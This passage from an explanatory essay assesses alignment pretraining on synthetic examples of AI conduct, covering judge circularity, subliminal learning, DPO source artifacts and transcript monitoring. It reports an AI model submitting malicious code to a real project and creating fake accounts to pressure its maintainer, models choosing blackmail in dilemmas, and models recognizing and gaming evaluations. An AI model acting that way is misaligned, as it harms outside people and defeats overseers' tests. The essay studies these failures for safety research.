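The results in the right-hand column matter more because they show that good examples also had an effect in scenarios outside the documents. But one language model wrote all the questions, in one format, from texts about AI safety, so the new questions are not very different from the old ones.

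The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 45% score may partly reflect a small model with no strong preference, and the rise to 51% only brings it to about chance level. Guessing can't explain the scores of 9% and 6%.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad conduct also did better than the model trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

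Good examples also worked when they were added only in a short extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. This gave 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of unsafe behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. The models were also too small for realistic tests with tools, and each version was trained only once. The experiment is good evidence that written examples change which of two actions a model picks, but it doesn't establish that they change what a capable agent does over a long task.

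### Could the texts make a model distrust its makers?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay its author calls speculative, suggests how this method could do harm. A capable model might recognize the documents as fabricated, since language models wrote them and nothing else in its training data refers to them. It might then adopt the role of a child who discovers that its parents lied about the world, and become distrustful and deceptive. Because pretraining has lasting effects, later training might not remove this attitude. The author recommends honest training data, such as a constitution that sets out principles without inventing facts.

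One reader pointed out that no experiment has shown the effect, and argued that a model would be more likely to resent later training that changed its values than earlier training that formed them. The reader also cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether a model absorbed its contents. Developers could also tell the model that the stories are synthetic and why they are there.

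The other reader doubted that a model would know enough about its own situation during pretraining to notice anything. By the time it knew enough, it would have read synthetic text written for many purposes and would have no particular reason to resent these documents.

The author answered that invented reports about AI misrepresent the world, unlike text meant to teach a skill. Slocum and colleagues also used about 20 million tokens, far fewer than the 11 billion that Tice's team generated. They found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge were fragile.

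The replies seem stronger than the objection, which depends on several unproven steps. But the objection does give a reason to prefer stories that are clearly fiction over invented podcast transcripts that look real. The transcripts make a false claim, whereas the stories, like the invented Mars colony that a search agent can practice on, do not. Kutasov and colleagues used both kinds of text, although they told Claude to invent as few facts as possible. Researchers could test the worry by training two copies of a model on the same documents, with labels in only one set, and comparing how each copy describes and treats its developers.

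### When the author is also the judge

In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the final revisions. The constitution came from people, but Claude interpreted it in each case. A mistaken idea of good conduct could therefore shape both the example and the review, a problem similar to the circular safety labels of world models.

The team ran into a problem like this when they selected responses with the model that scores Claude's answers during ordinary training. The results were even worse than the 15% achieved with the other filter. The team believes the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

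As with other verifiers, a second model used as a judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the examples. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after correcting for accuracy. Repeated filtering can also pull a model toward its verifier's belief, which here would be the judge's idea of good conduct.

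A model can also pass on traits that no judge could find by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful answers spread the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Models with the same starting point share internal structure, so training one to imitate some of the other's output also makes it more like the other in unrelated ways.

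This matters whenever one version of a model writes training data for another version with the same origin. A developer can read every example of good conduct, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a fault of the model that wrote them. Choosing a well-behaved model to write the examples is a sensible precaution, and Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct in the dilemmas. The trained model still needs testing, because inspecting the text cannot rule out this kind of transfer.

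These results might suggest taking examples from as many different models as possible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that this can backfire. They trained six small language models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, using a method called direct preference optimization. In simplified form, each pair contributes the loss

−log σ(β × [gain(y₊) − gain(y₋)])

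y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the rejected one, and the gain is how much training has raised the logarithm of a response's probability. The function σ turns the difference between the two gains into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly that difference counts. The loss falls when the model favors the preferred response, whatever feature it uses to tell the two apart.

The team built the pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts about safety. They then tried 100 harmful requests on each trained model, and GPT-4o judged how many attacks succeeded. These are the averages over the six models:

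| Source of preferred and rejected responses | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Preferred from GPT-4o, rejected from the model itself | 54% |
| Preferred from larger open models, rejected from the model itself | 55% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 22% |
| Both from the model itself, chosen by a reward model | 14% |
| Original pairs labeled by people | 26% |

When GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, a very simple classifier could tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the training loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. The models had probably learned to sound like GPT-4o instead of learning what makes a response safe. Matching the responses for length, formatting or relevance did not fix the problem in a similar dataset, so the exact cues remain unknown.

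The gap between the pool of 11 models and self-generated responses is less certain. On a cruder measure, based only on refusal phrases, the pool did as well as or better than self-generated responses for all six models. The safer conclusion is that both responses in a pair should come from similar sources. The judge is the part that has to be independent, and in the best method a separate reward model chose between the responses.

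### Knowing what is harmful and doing it anyway

A model may learn what good conduct is and still not follow it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

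The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

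By May 2026 Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably trained on written examples of good conduct. Nobody can say whether those examples made the attacks rarer, because there is no version of the model trained without them for comparison. But the incident shows that a model's correct answers about right and wrong are weak evidence of how it will act. This is a reason to give less weight to tests like the one by Tice and colleagues, in which a model only has to pick the better of two described actions.

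The same gap may explain why self-written advice worked. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail in the dilemmas, but training it on advice it had written and revised itself almost eliminated such behavior. Its judgment as an adviser was evidently better than its conduct as an agent, and training transferred some of that judgment to its conduct. If so, the method can bring a model's conduct closer to its best judgment but can't correct errors in that judgment.

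### Evidence that doesn't come from the generator

Testers can use scenarios that had no part in producing the training data. Ideally, people outside the company would write these scenarios after training and make them different in kind from the examples, for instance by testing tool use if the examples are about giving advice. However, a model may recognize that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it had become much better at recognizing them. Training on dilemmas could plausibly make this worse, since the model learns what a test looks like along with the right response.

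Interpretability offers a partial remedy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. The same tools can look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down, which Lindsey considers increasingly necessary because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Internal signals are more independent than a model's own account of itself. But researchers still have to interpret them, and if they rely on examples the same model labeled, they can reintroduce its blind spots.

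Outside auditors are less likely to share a developer's assumptions, and the UK institute's test exposed conduct that Anthropic's training had not prevented. After this and other incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

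Records of what models have done are the most direct evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from internal tests and training, for cases where a model had reached the real internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some of the tests with internet access.

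Claude was again the judge, so people would need to check a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Such a sample can easily miss rare misconduct. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the 472 million that the first scan did not flag and found nothing wrong, as many as one in 1,000, or about 472,000 transcripts, could still plausibly contain misconduct. Tests that deliberately put a model under pressure reveal problems in far fewer runs, as the institute's did in 43.
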